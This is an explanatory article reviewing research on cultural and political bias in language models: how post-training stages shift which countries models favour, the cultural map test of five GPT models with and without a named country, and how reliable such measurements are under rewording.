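US bias = share of replies that contain the US answer − share expected by coincidence

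Some countries share the US answer (the drinking age is also 21 in Indonesia), so the bias measure subtracts the matches expected by coincidence. Across 32 models, 50% of replies contained the US answer and coincidence would account for 26%, which leaves a bias of 24 percentage points. In every model family, the post-trained models had a higher US bias than their base versions.

Much of the increase in US bias came from longer lists of answers. Post-trained models tend to give several answers where base models give one, and the models whose lists grew most also gained most in US bias (a correlation of 0.95). For example, when asked in Korean for the international phone code, one model gave the code for Korea and then those for the US, Canada and Japan. On average across all 32 models, 17.5% of replies added the US answer to a correct local one, and 6.5% replaced the local answer with the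 US one, which is clearly worse for a local user. Post-training also tended to spread answers more evenly among countries that share a language, so a few large countries dominated the Spanish answers less.

On the evidence of these two studies, then, post-training makes models mention more countries but doesn't spread the extra mentions evenly.

### Example answers

The first stage of post-training, in which the model trains on example answers, seems to have the largest effect. OLMo's developers publish a version of the model from each stage, so Fernandez de Landa and colleagues could see when the preferences appeared. In OLMo 2 7B, the first stage raised mentions of the US from 8 to 49 per 100 answered questions, and mentions of Japan from 5 to 12. In OLMo 3 7B, it raised mentions of Japan from 5 to 32 but lowered mentions of the US from 26 to 17. The later stages mostly changed these figures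 less.

The two OLMo models come from the same laboratory, yet one shifted toward the US and the other toward Japan. The most likely reason is that their example answers differed, but it's not clear how. Sahu and colleagues found that the cultural prompts in Dolci, which comes from the OLMo 3 project, mention India more often than any other place. Yet after training on example answers, OLMo 3 7B named Japan four times as often as India. The replies, which Sahu and colleagues did not label, may explain this.

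Example answers can also change a model's opinions. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and tested them repeatedly along the way. Their 550 questions covered 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. The researchers defined drift as the change in the average probability of a stance between the start and end of a training stage:

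drift = probability of the stance at the end − probability at the start

One comparison used two sets of example answers, WildChat and Alpaca. WildChat consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides, and 72% of its relevant samples were neutral. Alpaca consists of machine-written tasks and answers, and 67% of its relevant samples were supportive. The smallest Llama model became much more neutral on immigration when trained on WildChat, with a drift of 0.38, and most of the change came in the first 9% of training. The same base model trained on Alpaca hardly became more neutral (0.01) but did become more supportive (0.15). The developers of these datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, but training on the data also changed the opinions the model expressed.

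Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the mix of opinions directly. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups of Americans disagree, including 200 that divide Democrats and Republicans, and reworded each training question 25 times. They then built 11 training sets in which one group's majority answers made up 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. After training a model, they calculated

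agreement with group 1 = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave each group's majority answer. If training simply reproduced the mixture, a set with 70% Democratic answers would give an agreement of 0.7.

The models exaggerated the imbalance. On questions covered in training, a group that supplied most of the answers got an even larger share of the model's agreement. This held for all three base models and every sequence of training methods. The preference carried over more weakly to other questions. Liu and colleagues got similar results when they compared full probabilities instead of only the most likely answer, so forcing the model to choose doesn't fully explain the exaggeration. It also persisted when they mixed in ordinary task data.

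If the same thing happens with countries, a modest American majority among the opinions in example answers could produce a strongly American default. This extrapolates from groups within one country, and from training sets with many more opinion questions than a typical collection of example answers. Neither experiment varied the pretraining text, so we can't use them to work out what fraction of a model's cultural bias comes from each stage. They do show that example answers can quickly override what a model learned in pretraining.

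### Preference data

The next stage usually changes opinions less. Bhatia and colleagues trained their models further on UltraFeedback and on another common preference dataset, using three different algorithms, and concluded that values hardly moved. For UltraFeedback, they report the drift on three topics, and most of the figures are 0.13 or less. But under one algorithm, support on climate change rose by 0.27, more than the effect of Alpaca on support for immigration.

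The effect is generally small because both replies in a pair tend to take the same side. They differ more in length, tone or style, so the model learns little about which opinion to prefer. To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues took 9,453 prompts from the same two datasets and had a Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing reply to each. When they marked the supportive replies as better, direct preference optimization raised support for immigration by 0.53. This algorithm makes the better reply in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. Another algorithm, PPO, which penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point, had almost no effect.

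Durmus and colleagues found that the amount of training on human feedback had little effect on whose opinions their model's answers resembled, which seemed to point to the pretraining text as the cause. But the feedback could not have moved the model much if the replies in each pair that raters compared expressed similar values. The result also doesn't rule out example answers as a source of the bias.

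Training on preference data also does little to correct a bias the model already has. Liu and colleagues started with models that leaned to different degrees toward Democrats or Republicans, then retrained them on new mixtures of opinions from both sides. A second round of training on example answers made every model agree equally with both sides when the mixture was roughly balanced. With direct preference optimization, a balanced mixture left the models close to where they had started, and the most one-sided models needed a clear majority of opposing opinions. When the sequence included reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and learns from their scores, some models stayed unbalanced whatever the mixture.

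Early training also affects how a model responds to prompts. Liu and colleagues told models to ignore earlier instructions and choose the answer of the group they agreed with less. This changed 58% of the relevant answers from models that were balanced after both their first and second stages of post-training, but only 5% from models that leaned Democratic after the first stage and became balanced in the second. Both kinds of model look the same on a questionnaire. Their different reactions may help explain why a cultural prompt works better on one model than on another with a similar default, though the prompts in this experiment didn't name a country.

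### Reasoning data

OpenThoughts is mostly mathematics, and less than 1% of its prompts have cultural content. That doesn't show whether training on such data leaves cultural bias unchanged or erases what the model learned earlier. Sahu and colleagues raise the second possibility, but say they don't know how much cultural knowledge post-training overwrites.

The first conclusion is doubtful because training data can pass on a preference even when none of the text is about it. Liu and colleagues trained models to favor one group, then had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary datasets covering common sense, exam questions and mathematical word problems. They then trained smaller models on these answers. In every combination they tried, the smaller model shifted toward the group the original model favored, even when the training data was all mathematics. The shift was weakest,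 but still present, when the smaller model came from the Qwen family. Much of today's reasoning data is machine-written, so a dataset like OpenThoughts could affect a model's values despite its 0.8%.

There is less evidence on how reasoning data affects which countries a model names. After training on example answers, a version of OLMo 3 trained to reason at length named Japan more often than the standard version did (453 times compared with 395). After all its training, it named Japan less often and the US more often than the standard version. Models that reason before answering can therefore also favor these two countries.

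Reasoning seems to reduce the exaggeration of majority opinions. In a variant of their experiment, Liu and colleagues had models reason before answering. The models' agreement with each group then roughly matched that group's share of the training answers, so they still learned the imbalance in the data.

### Models built outside the West

A model's cultural bias does not seem to follow its developer's nationality. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) put Hofstede's 24 questions to five American and five Chinese models, telling each to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries, in each of 20 languages. Both groups' answers matched the US better than China, and the Chinese models matched the US even better than the American models did.

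The measure behind this result needs some care. For each country, Sukiennik and colleagues calculated

ratio = distance of the country from the 20-country average / error of the model for that country

A model that gave the 20-country average every time would score 1, because its error would equal the country's distance from the average. Across all models, the US scored highest at 1.99, followed by Germany at 1.13. China scored 0.87, and Bangladesh scored lowest at 0.59. Fifteen of the 20 countries scored below 1, so for most countries the models did worse than if they had just given the average. Chinese and American models both did poorly. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and three of the five Chinese ones were different sizes of Qwen, so the Chinese group is less varied than it looks.

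Since every prompt named a country, the study doesn't measure default answers. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) measures them for eight models and six countries. With no country in the prompt, five of the models were closest to the US. DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model, was the closest, with a total distance of 52 points over Hofstede's six dimensions, compared with 87 for GPT-5. DeepSeek's models were also the furthest from China, by more than 40 points per dimension. Some American models were not especially close to the US. Llama 3.1 came close to Iran, and GPT-4 was reasonably close to every country tested except the US. Hofstede scores include an arbitrary constant, so the exact distances depend on how the researchers set it.

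One reason for such results is that developers in different countries often start from the same model. *Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (2024) compares 35 Japanese and multilingual models. Japanese developers made several of them by training Llama 3 and other English models further on 18 to 175 billion tokens of Japanese text, so these models began with everything the English models had learned. Other Japanese models in the comparison started from scratch.

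Developers who start from scratch still draw on much of the same public material, including Common Crawl and sets of example answers. WildChat, for example, contains replies from GPT-3.5, an American model. If a Chinese or French company trains its own model on them, it may acquire some of GPT-3.5's tendencies, even from replies that have nothing to do with values.

A developer's choices can still make a difference. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found that three base versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 mentioned China 32 to 67 times in their English answers. After post-training, the same models mentioned it 140 to 310 times, while the other five models in the comparison mentioned it less often than before. Alibaba's post-training evidently made China more prominent, though even these models mentioned Japan or the US more often.

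## The cultural map test: default answers and the effect of naming a country

Most researchers who compare a model's cultural values with those of different countries use the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map. The map turns ten survey answers into two coordinates, so a single distance can show whether a prompt has brought a model closer to a country. Tao and colleagues used it to test cultural prompting on five models and more than a hundred countries, and later studies mostly copy, extend or criticize their procedure.

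In the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values and measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values and measures how free people are from family obligations when they plan their lives. Tolerance of foreigners and of different sexual orientations, support for gender equality and concern for the environment are associated with self-expression values.

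### From ten answers to a point on the map

These are the ten questions, slightly shortened, with the axis that each one mainly affects:

| Question | Possible answers | Main axis |
|---|---|---|
| How happy are you? | 1 (very) to 4 (not at all) | Horizontal |
| Can you trust most people? | Yes, or you need to be very careful | Horizontal |
| Have you signed a petition? | Have, might, never would | Horizontal |
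| How justifiable is homosexuality? | 1 (never) to 10 (always) | Horizontal |
| Which two of four national goals matter most? | Order, more say in government, fighting rising prices, free speech | Horizontal |
| How important is God in your life? | 1 (not at all) to 10 (very) | Vertical |
| Would greater respect for authority be good? | Good, don't mind, bad | Vertical |
| How justifiable is abortion? | 1 (never) to 10 (always) | Vertical |
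| How proud are you of your nationality? | 1 (very) to 4 (not at all) | Vertical |
| Which qualities should children learn at home? | Up to five of eleven | Vertical |

The first step is to code every answer as a number. This is simple for eight of the questions. For the national goals, the code runs from 1 to 3, depending on how many of the two chosen goals are "post-materialist" (more say in government and free speech). For the children's qualities, only four of the eleven count. Independence and determination move the score toward the secular end, and religious faith and obedience move it toward the traditional end.

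The next step is standardization. A ten-point question would otherwise outweigh a three-point one, so researchers convert each answer to

z = (answer − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation come from the human respondents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that answers to the authority question averaged 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.6. A reply of 1 would then become −0.83 and a reply of 3 would become +2.5.

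Principal component analysis then reduces the ten standardized answers to two scores. It relies on the fact that some answers go together. People who say that God is very important to them also tend to object to abortion, for example, so one combined score can carry much of the information in both answers. The method looks for the weighted sum of all ten answers on which people differ most:

PC1 = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀

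The analysis then finds a second weighted sum, PC2, that is uncorrelated with PC1 and captures as much of the remaining differences as possible. Finally, a rotation turns the two axes so that each question counts heavily on one and only a little on the other, which makes the axes easier to interpret. The weights come entirely from human answers. Researchers apply the same weights to a model's answers, so those answers don't affect the shape of the map.

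The two scores account for 39% of the variation among individual respondents in the data that Tao and colleagues used, but more than 70% of the variation between countries, according to Inglehart and Welzel. The map is therefore much better at distinguishing countries than individuals.

The last step rescales the scores to the coordinates of the official map:

x = 1.81 · PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 · PC2 − 0.01

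The added constants shift all points equally, so they don't affect distances, but the multipliers make a one-point difference in PC1 count for about 12% more than the same difference in PC2. Researchers calculate distances from the coordinates because the World Values Survey's published maps are hand-drawn approximations.

To get a country's position, Tao and colleagues calculated x and y for every respondent, averaged them for each survey year, and then averaged the yearly results between 2005 and 2022, so a position can blend opinions from well over a decade. They excluded Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan because each had no valid answers to at least one of the ten questions, which left 107 of the 112 countries and territories.

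### Cultural distance

With coordinates for both the model and the country, the cultural distance is

d = √[(x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²]

In an invented example, a country sits at (−0.8, −0.4) and a model's default answers put it at (1.6, 0.6), so the distance between them is √(2.4² + 1.0²) = 2.6. If naming the country moves the model to (−0.2, −1.2), the distance falls to √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0, a reduction of 62%. But the distance alone doesn't show that the model's answers have gone from more secular than those of the country's people to more traditional.

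The distance also hides errors on individual questions. If a model's answers show too little happiness and too much trust in strangers, the two errors can cancel out on the horizontal axis. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, warn that two models with identical coordinates may differ substantially in their answers. Instead of using the map, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares answers question by question on 101 questions from the World Values Survey.

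Comparing a single reply with an average creates another difficulty. In a country where nearly everyone calls greater respect for authority a good thing, a reply of 1 almost matches the mean. If half of a country's people trust strangers and half don't, neither of the two possible replies is close to the mean. The test is therefore probably easier to pass for countries where most people agree. Averaging over several wordings of the prompt helps only if the replies differ between wordings.

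### The default positions of five GPT models

Tao and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released between 2020 and 2024. To get default answers, they used the "average human being" prompt from the authority example, plus nine versions that replaced this phrase with others such as "typical person", "individual" or "world citizen". They calculated a position for each wording and averaged the ten positions. They tested GPT-3 with only the original wording, because OpenAI withdrew the model before they could try the rest.

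For the four later models, Tao and colleagues list the countries at the shortest and longest distances:

| Model | Closest | Farthest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden 0.24, Norway 0.58, Denmark 0.74 | Jordan 5.14, Libya 5.04, Ghana 4.99 |
| GPT-4 | Australia 0.86, Iceland 0.97, New Zealand 0.98 | Jordan 4.19, Moldova 4.17, Tunisia 4.11 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands 0.21, Switzerland 0.28, Iceland 0.31 | Jordan 4.34, Libya 4.22, Tunisia 4.16 |
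| GPT-4o | Finland 0.20, Andorra 0.21, Netherlands 0.45 | Jordan 4.10, Libya 4.00, Ghana 3.95 |

On the map, these models' defaults are mostly northern European, and the United States isn't among the three closest countries for any of them. *The American Ghost in the Machine* found that most of its models were closest to the US, but it used a different survey, Hofstede's questionnaire. It also compared the models only with the US, France, India, Iran, Japan and China, so no Nordic country could have come out closest. "Western" is therefore a safer description of the default than "American".

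All five models leaned toward self-expression to a similar degree. They differed more on the vertical axis, which runs from traditional to secular values, but with no trend from older to newer models. Tao and colleagues describe GPT-4o as more secular and GPT-4-turbo as more traditional. The two models were 0.45 and 0.21 from the Netherlands, so they were at most 0.66 apart, which is small compared with the distance to Jordan.

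These positions are easier to criticize than defaults usually are because the default prompt asks for the answers of an average human being, who doesn't share Finnish values. A model that followed the instruction literally would give answers close to the world average.

Two of the questions hardly make sense without a country. One asks how proud "you" are of your nationality, and another asks what the aims of "this country" should be. Any reply presupposes a country, so the model's default position on the map may partly reflect which one it assumes when it has to answer. A request for help with an email doesn't require the model to assume one.

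### How much naming a country helped

Tao and colleagues then named each country in all ten wordings, as in the Jordan prompt, and left everything else unchanged. With 107 countries, ten questions and ten wordings, each model after GPT-3 received 10,700 prompts. GPT-3.5-turbo did not answer all the questions for Libya, so its figures cover 106 countries.

| Model | Mean distance by default | Mean distance with country named | Share of distance removed | Countries that improved |
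|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 12% | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 16% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 39% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 35% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 35% | 71.0% |

The mean distance fell by a statistically significant amount for every model. The prompt worked much better on GPT-4 and its successors than on the two older models, which may explain why Cao and colleagues got poor results with country prompts in 2023.

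The last two columns measure different things. With GPT-3, answers moved closer for four out of five countries, but the mean distance barely changed, so most of the gains must have been small or offset by losses elsewhere. GPT-4o had the smallest remaining distance of the five models but the lowest share of countries that improved, at 76 of 107.

Even for GPT-4o, most of the distance remained after the prompt named a country. The remaining distance averaged 1.57, which Tao and colleagues compare to the distance between GPT-4o's default position and Uruguay.

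The five omitted countries all have Muslim majorities, and the models' default positions were generally farthest from African and Islamic countries. Including the five would probably have raised the average default distance. It might also have raised the average gain, if the prompt had worked as well for Egypt as it did for Jordan.

### Which countries gained and which lost

Jordan shows how well the prompt can work. GPT-4o's default position was farther from Jordan than from any other country, and naming Jordan removed more than nine tenths of that distance. Tao and colleagues also list the five countries and territories for which naming the country increased the distance most:

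| Country or territory | Default distance | Distance when named | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 | −3.74 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 | +2.23 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 | +2.13 |
| Andorra | 0.21 | 2.26 | +2.05 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 | +2.03 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 | +1.54 |

Part of the explanation is that the distance between a model's answers and a country's can't fall below zero. So a prompt can reduce it by at most the default distance, which is 4.10 for Jordan and only 0.20 for Finland. There is no such limit on how much a prompt can increase the distance.

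Suppose GPT-4o had missed every country it was told to represent by the same distance, its average of 1.57. The prompt would then have made its answers less accurate for every country with a default distance below 1.57 and more accurate for every country above it. A list of which countries gained and lost therefore doesn't by itself show that a model represents some countries better than others, because some countries lost simply because the default was already good.

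But when the prompt named Finland, Luxembourg, Andorra or Switzerland, GPT-4o's answers ended up more than 2.2 units from that country's position, well above the average distance. Its default answers were only 0.20 from Finland, so naming Finland must have moved them by at least 2.23 units. An exaggerated picture of Finland in the training text could have this effect, as in the simplified formula for default and prompted answers. But the distances can't confirm this, because they don't show which way the answers moved.

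A user who wanted GPT-4o to answer survey questions as Finns do would have done far better by not mentioning Finland.

Taiwan doesn't fit this explanation. Its default distance of 2.40 was almost the same as the average for all countries, so there was plenty of room for improvement. If GPT-4o had missed Taiwan by the average amount when the country was named, the distance would have fallen by 0.83. Instead, it rose by 1.54, which put GPT-4o almost as far from Taiwan as its default position was from Ghana.

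The problem must therefore lie in what GPT-4o associated with Taiwan. Its training text may have focused on Taiwanese traditions, or the model may have confused Taiwan with other Chinese-speaking societies. Tao and colleagues don't give a cause, and two distances aren't enough to identify one.

### The recommendation and its limits

Tao and colleagues suggest that people use cultural prompting, together with ongoing evaluation, to reduce cultural bias. They call the method "simple, flexible, and accessible", in contrast to fine-tuning, which few can afford. They also say it is not a complete solution, since it failed to reduce bias for 19% to 29% of countries, depending on the model.

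The researchers' own caveats limit the recommendation further. All the prompts were in English, and the ten wordings were too similar to fully test how much wording matters. Every answer was a number, a letter or a short list, so the researchers call for further work on longer texts and more complicated tasks. Because the models were closed, outsiders can't study why they answered as they did and may not be able to repeat the test later.

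For most countries, naming the country in the prompt brought a GPT model's short English survey answers closer to the national average. This evidence doesn't show that a letter or a policy memo written with the same prompt would suit the country better.

Tao and colleagues advise users to check a model's output for cultural bias, especially users outside the English-speaking world and Protestant Europe. This is good advice for default answers, but their figures suggest almost the opposite for cultural prompts, because four of the five largest losses from prompting were in Europe. For example, a Swiss user had more reason to distrust GPT-4o's answers "as a Swiss person" than its default answers.

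### Tests of newer models

Newer models have superseded all five GPT models in the study, but the Western default has persisted in the versions of the map test that several groups have run on later models. Nguyen and Ahmad tested 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers without naming a country in the prompt. All ten that they could place landed on the self-expression side of the map. They couldn't place the other two because Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT refused the one about national pride.

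The models were far apart within the self-expression half, although some of that spread is measurement noise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was at (1.28, 0.39) and GPT-4o mini at (6.05, −1.72). GPT-4o was at (3.66, 0.18), which is 0.45 from Tao and colleagues' reference position of (3.35, 0.50). That is more than twice the distance that had separated GPT-4o from Finland. The test can reliably show that a model's default is Western, but it isn't precise enough to show that it is Finnish.

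The effect of naming a country has held up too. Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, found it in five open-weight models. More recent evidence comes from Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, who tested four models on 40 countries:

| Model | Mean distance by default | Mean distance with country named | Share of distance removed |
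|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 65% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.53 | 0.15 | 71% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.62 | 0.24 | 61% |

These distances can't be compared directly with the much larger ones from Tao and colleagues, because the units are different. Daryani and colleagues weighted the questions equally on each axis instead of using principal component analysis, and on their map the average country is 0.40 from the center. A model that always answered with the center of the map would therefore miss by about 0.40 on average. All four models did worse than that by default and much better when the country was named.

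The share of the distance removed is easier to compare between the studies, and it rose from about 35% for GPT-4o to between 61% and 71%. Better models are one likely reason, but Daryani and colleagues also changed the question. They asked what percentage of a country's adults would choose each answer, whereas Tao and colleagues told the model to answer as an average person and pick one. Percentages, unlike a single choice, can match the split of opinion in a divided public. Nobody has run a matching test of GPT-4o on the new questions or GPT-5.5 on the old ones, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the models.

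The 40 countries don't include Finland, Luxembourg, Andorra or Switzerland, so the study can't show whether newer models still misrepresent them. Leaving out countries close to the default also tends to raise the average gain, because answers for those countries have the least room to improve.

When the prompt names a country, the remaining error is still toward the default for most of the models. GPT-5.5, Claude and Qwen placed countries too far toward self-expression, by 0.04 to 0.12 units on average, while Gemini showed no such bias. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) also reports that answers with a country prompt consistently stop short of the country's real position. Newer models therefore seem more likely to move too little than to overshoot, as GPT-4o must have done with Finland, though Finland itself remains untested.

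The newer models' answers about countries are also somewhat out of date. Daryani and colleagues compared each model's answers for a country with that country's successive surveys, going back to about 1999. When the prompt named no year, the best-fitting survey was on average 4.5 years older than the latest one for Gemini and 7.0 years older for Claude. Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt made almost no difference. For ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models reproduced only 45% to 68% of the typical change.

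This may help explain why Taiwan was still among the five countries that the four newer models placed least accurately, along with Thailand, South Korea and Japan. Values in Taiwan and Thailand have moved steadily in one direction over the surveys, and those in Japan and South Korea have reversed course, so outdated information about any of the four would be a poor guide to its current values. Outdated information should have mattered less in the earlier test, however, because Tao and colleagues averaged each country's surveys since 2005. It is unlikely to be the main reason GPT-4o ended up 3.94 units away from Taiwan.

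## Whether the measured effects survive rewording and retesting

A test of a language model's cultural values is reliable if the model gets about the same result when researchers repeat the test or reword it without changing the meaning. It is valid if the result reflects whose values the model's answers resemble. A bathroom scale that always shows three kilos too many is reliable but not valid. A test must be reliable to be valid, but a reliable test may still measure something else, such as the model's habit of picking the first option.

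Validity is harder to check than reliability, because questionnaires written for people rely on assumptions about people. For example, the cultural map's two scores assume that certain answers are correlated, as they are in human data. If a model's answers aren't, its scores mean something different from a person's. Before comparing groups of people, survey researchers check for a similar problem by testing measurement invariance. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) points out that scores from two language samples aren't directly comparable if even the weakest form of this test fails. Most retests of language models have checked reliability rather than validity.

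### Thirty wordings of the same request

Nguyen and Ahmad, whose 12 models answered the map's ten questions without a country in the prompt, used 30 different opening lines. Ten were the neutral ones from the original test. Ten were friendly ("We'd love to hear your genuine perspective") and ten were blunt, telling the model to answer "directly and decisively". The researchers also repeated one neutral wording ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine which of the likely replies a model gives. They then calculated, for each model and question,

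noise-to-signal ratio = (seed noise + wording noise) / spread between models

On the authority question, the answers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Chinese model, had a standard deviation of 0.52 between seeds and 0.49 between wordings. The standard deviation between the average answers of the 12 models was 0.59. The first two figures add up to about 1.7 times the third. When this ratio is above 1, a single reply can't reliably show how a model differs from the others.

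The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 cases with enough usable answers, and exceeded 2 in 14. The models differed a great deal:

| Model | Median ratio | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.00 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.00 | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 60% |
| Yi-6B | 1.65 | 90% |

Claude's noise figures are too low because the researchers could not vary its seed and counted seed noise as zero. GPT-4o was much less stable than its smaller version under the same procedure, so a larger model isn't necessarily more reliable.

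The questions about abortion and national goals were the least reliable, while those about respect for authority and the qualities children should learn were the most reliable. Small changes to a question also affected the results. Asking about "the role of God" instead of how important God is raised the median ratio for that question from 0.95 to 1.45.

Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units on the map, about as far as GPT-4o's default position was from the average country in the original test. But Mistral was the extreme case, and Qwen2.5-3B moved by only 0.11. Mistral's answers were also unusually erratic. It gave a usable answer to the question about God for only 18 of the 30 wordings, and those answers had a standard deviation of 3.74 on a ten-point scale.

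Rewording the question often changed Claude's answer on homosexuality, but usually not by much. The answer differed from its answer to the first wording for 25 of the other 29 wordings. That count includes any change, even from 8 to 7, and the standard deviation was only 1.23 on a ten-point scale.

### Why a shared bias can look like noise

The ratio compares noise with the differences between models, so it is a poor guide to a bias that all models share. Suppose all 12 models answered that homosexuality is always justifiable (10 out of 10), apart from an occasional 9. The spread between models would be close to zero and the ratio could be huge, even though every model would be about as far as the scale allows from a country where most people answer 1. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Mistral-7B did answer 10 whenever they gave a usable answer.

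The ratio is appropriate for deciding whether GPT-4o is more secular than Claude. For deciding whether a model is closer to Japan than to Jordan, the noise should instead be compared with the difference between those countries. Their averages on the authority question are 1.63 apart, so the ratio for Qwen2.5-1.5B would be 0.6 instead of 1.7.

The noise estimate is also on the high side, because adding the two standard deviations assumes the worst case. If the two kinds of noise are independent, the usual measure is the square root of the sum of their squares. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge this but chose the stricter rule. With the usual measure, their figures give a ratio above 1 in just under 40 cases instead of 49. The ratio also describes a single reply, whereas positions on the map are averages over ten wordings, and averaging cancels much of the random noise. It doesn't remove the effect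 of tone, however, if all ten wordings have the same tone.

This is why the lean toward self-expression values could replicate despite so much noise. The ten models the researchers could place averaged (2.97, 0.59), only 0.39 units from the reference position in the original test. Both the friendly and the blunt tone tended to push models further toward self-expression, so the neutral wording didn't create the lean.

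### Refusals and the Arabic model

Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer questions about homosexuality and abortion with all 30 wordings, so it could not be placed on the cultural map. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that such gaps aren't random, because safety training makes models avoid sensitive subjects, often the ones on which cultures differ most. The map will become harder to use as more models avoid these subjects.

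AceGPT, the Arabic model, was less consistent in its refusal on national pride. It gave no usable answer with any of the 30 wordings, but gave usable answers in five of the ten repetitions with different seeds. It also answered the question about happiness, which is not a sensitive subject, for only six of the 30 wordings. These failures may occur because this small model often fails to reply with just a number.

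Nguyen and Ahmad use AceGPT to question whether training text causes the Western default. They argue that if it did, a model trained on Arabic text should give answers closer to those of Arab countries, and AceGPT did not. They conclude that the Western default may come more from the questionnaire than from the training text.

AceGPT is a weak test of this because its Arabic text came late in training and much of what it learned about answering questions came from an American model. *AceGPT, Localizing Large Language Models in Arabic* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes how its developers started from Llama 2, an English-focused model, and trained the 7B version further on 19.2 billion tokens of Arabic and 10.8 billion of English. For post-training they collected real questions from Arabic speakers, but GPT-4 wrote the Arabic answers. GPT-4 also chose the better of two replies for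 about half of the preference data.

Nguyen and Ahmad filled in AceGPT's missing answer on national pride with the middle of the scale, which put the model at about (0.5, 1.5), near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe. They take this as evidence against the training-text explanation. But with that answer filled in, AceGPT was less inclined toward self-expression than any of the ten models with a proper position. Arabic text should move a model in that direction, although AceGPT's score on the other axis was too secular to fit the explanation. Because so many answers were missing, the position is weak evidence either way. A better test would compare AceGPT with Llama 2 to see what the extra training changed.

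### Answer order, rating scales and cover letters

Khan and colleagues tested five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 opinion questions with four possible answers. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. Both changes significantly affected the answers, often by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their human data. Reversing the options can therefore shift a model's answers by more than the difference between two countries.

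They also looked for cultural preferences in a decision. GPT-4o rewrote 100 job applicants' cover letters for each of Hofstede's six dimensions, producing two versions with opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist. The five models then rated the letters. The researchers changed the rating procedure in four ways and counted a shift as significant if it would arise by chance less than 5% of the time:

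| What changed | Dimensions with a significant shift |
|---|---|
| Rating letters separately or against each other | 3 of 6 |
| Using a scale with four, five or six points | 5 of 6 |
| Rating as a hiring manager, job applicant or career coach | 3 of 6 |
| Giving reasons before the rating | 3 of 6 |

Some of these changes are substantial, since a job applicant and a hiring manager want different things from a letter, and people's ratings also change when they have to give reasons. The collectivist tone in the letters came from GPT-4o and may have little to do with how applicants in any country write. Still, the results are a good reason not to call a model "individualist" based on how it rated letters in one format.

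Removing a neutral option can create an apparent preference. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives differently depending on nationality, based on choices between two options. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from one country or another, for all pairs of 11 countries. It favored some nationalities on a four-point scale without a neutral option, but chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale that had one.

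Another common shortcut is to infer a model's overall cultural alignment from a few dimensions. To test this, the researchers grouped 65 countries by their scores on all six Hofstede dimensions, then regrouped them using fewer. With only one or two dimensions, the new groups matched the original ones little better than chance. This happened with both the models' answers and the human survey data, so the problem is with short questionnaires, not specifically with models.

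### Comparing single answers with national averages

The most damaging result for cultural prompting comes from the same 180 questions. Khan and colleagues told the models to answer as a typical person from each of the 15 countries, first with a hand-written prompt and then with one that software had optimized on half of the questions. They calculated

ratio = average distance between models and countries / average distance between countries

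The ratio was 6.14 with the hand-written prompt and 1.94 with the optimized one. The researchers concluded that people from other countries represent a country's views better than a model does, even when the model is told to imitate that country.

But the two distances aren't comparable, because one measures a model's single answers against national averages, as the cultural map test does. National averages tend to be close together, while a single answer on a four-point scale can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1 and is often far from every national average.

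A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If the standard deviation between countries is 0.114, two countries typically differ by about 0.114 × √2 = 0.16 on a question. Individuals vary much more. On the authority question, the standard deviation among Egyptians was 0.30 after rescaling the answers to run from 0 to 1. A real person who differed from the national average by that much on every question would get a ratio of

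√(0.30² + 0.16²) / 0.16 ≈ 2.1

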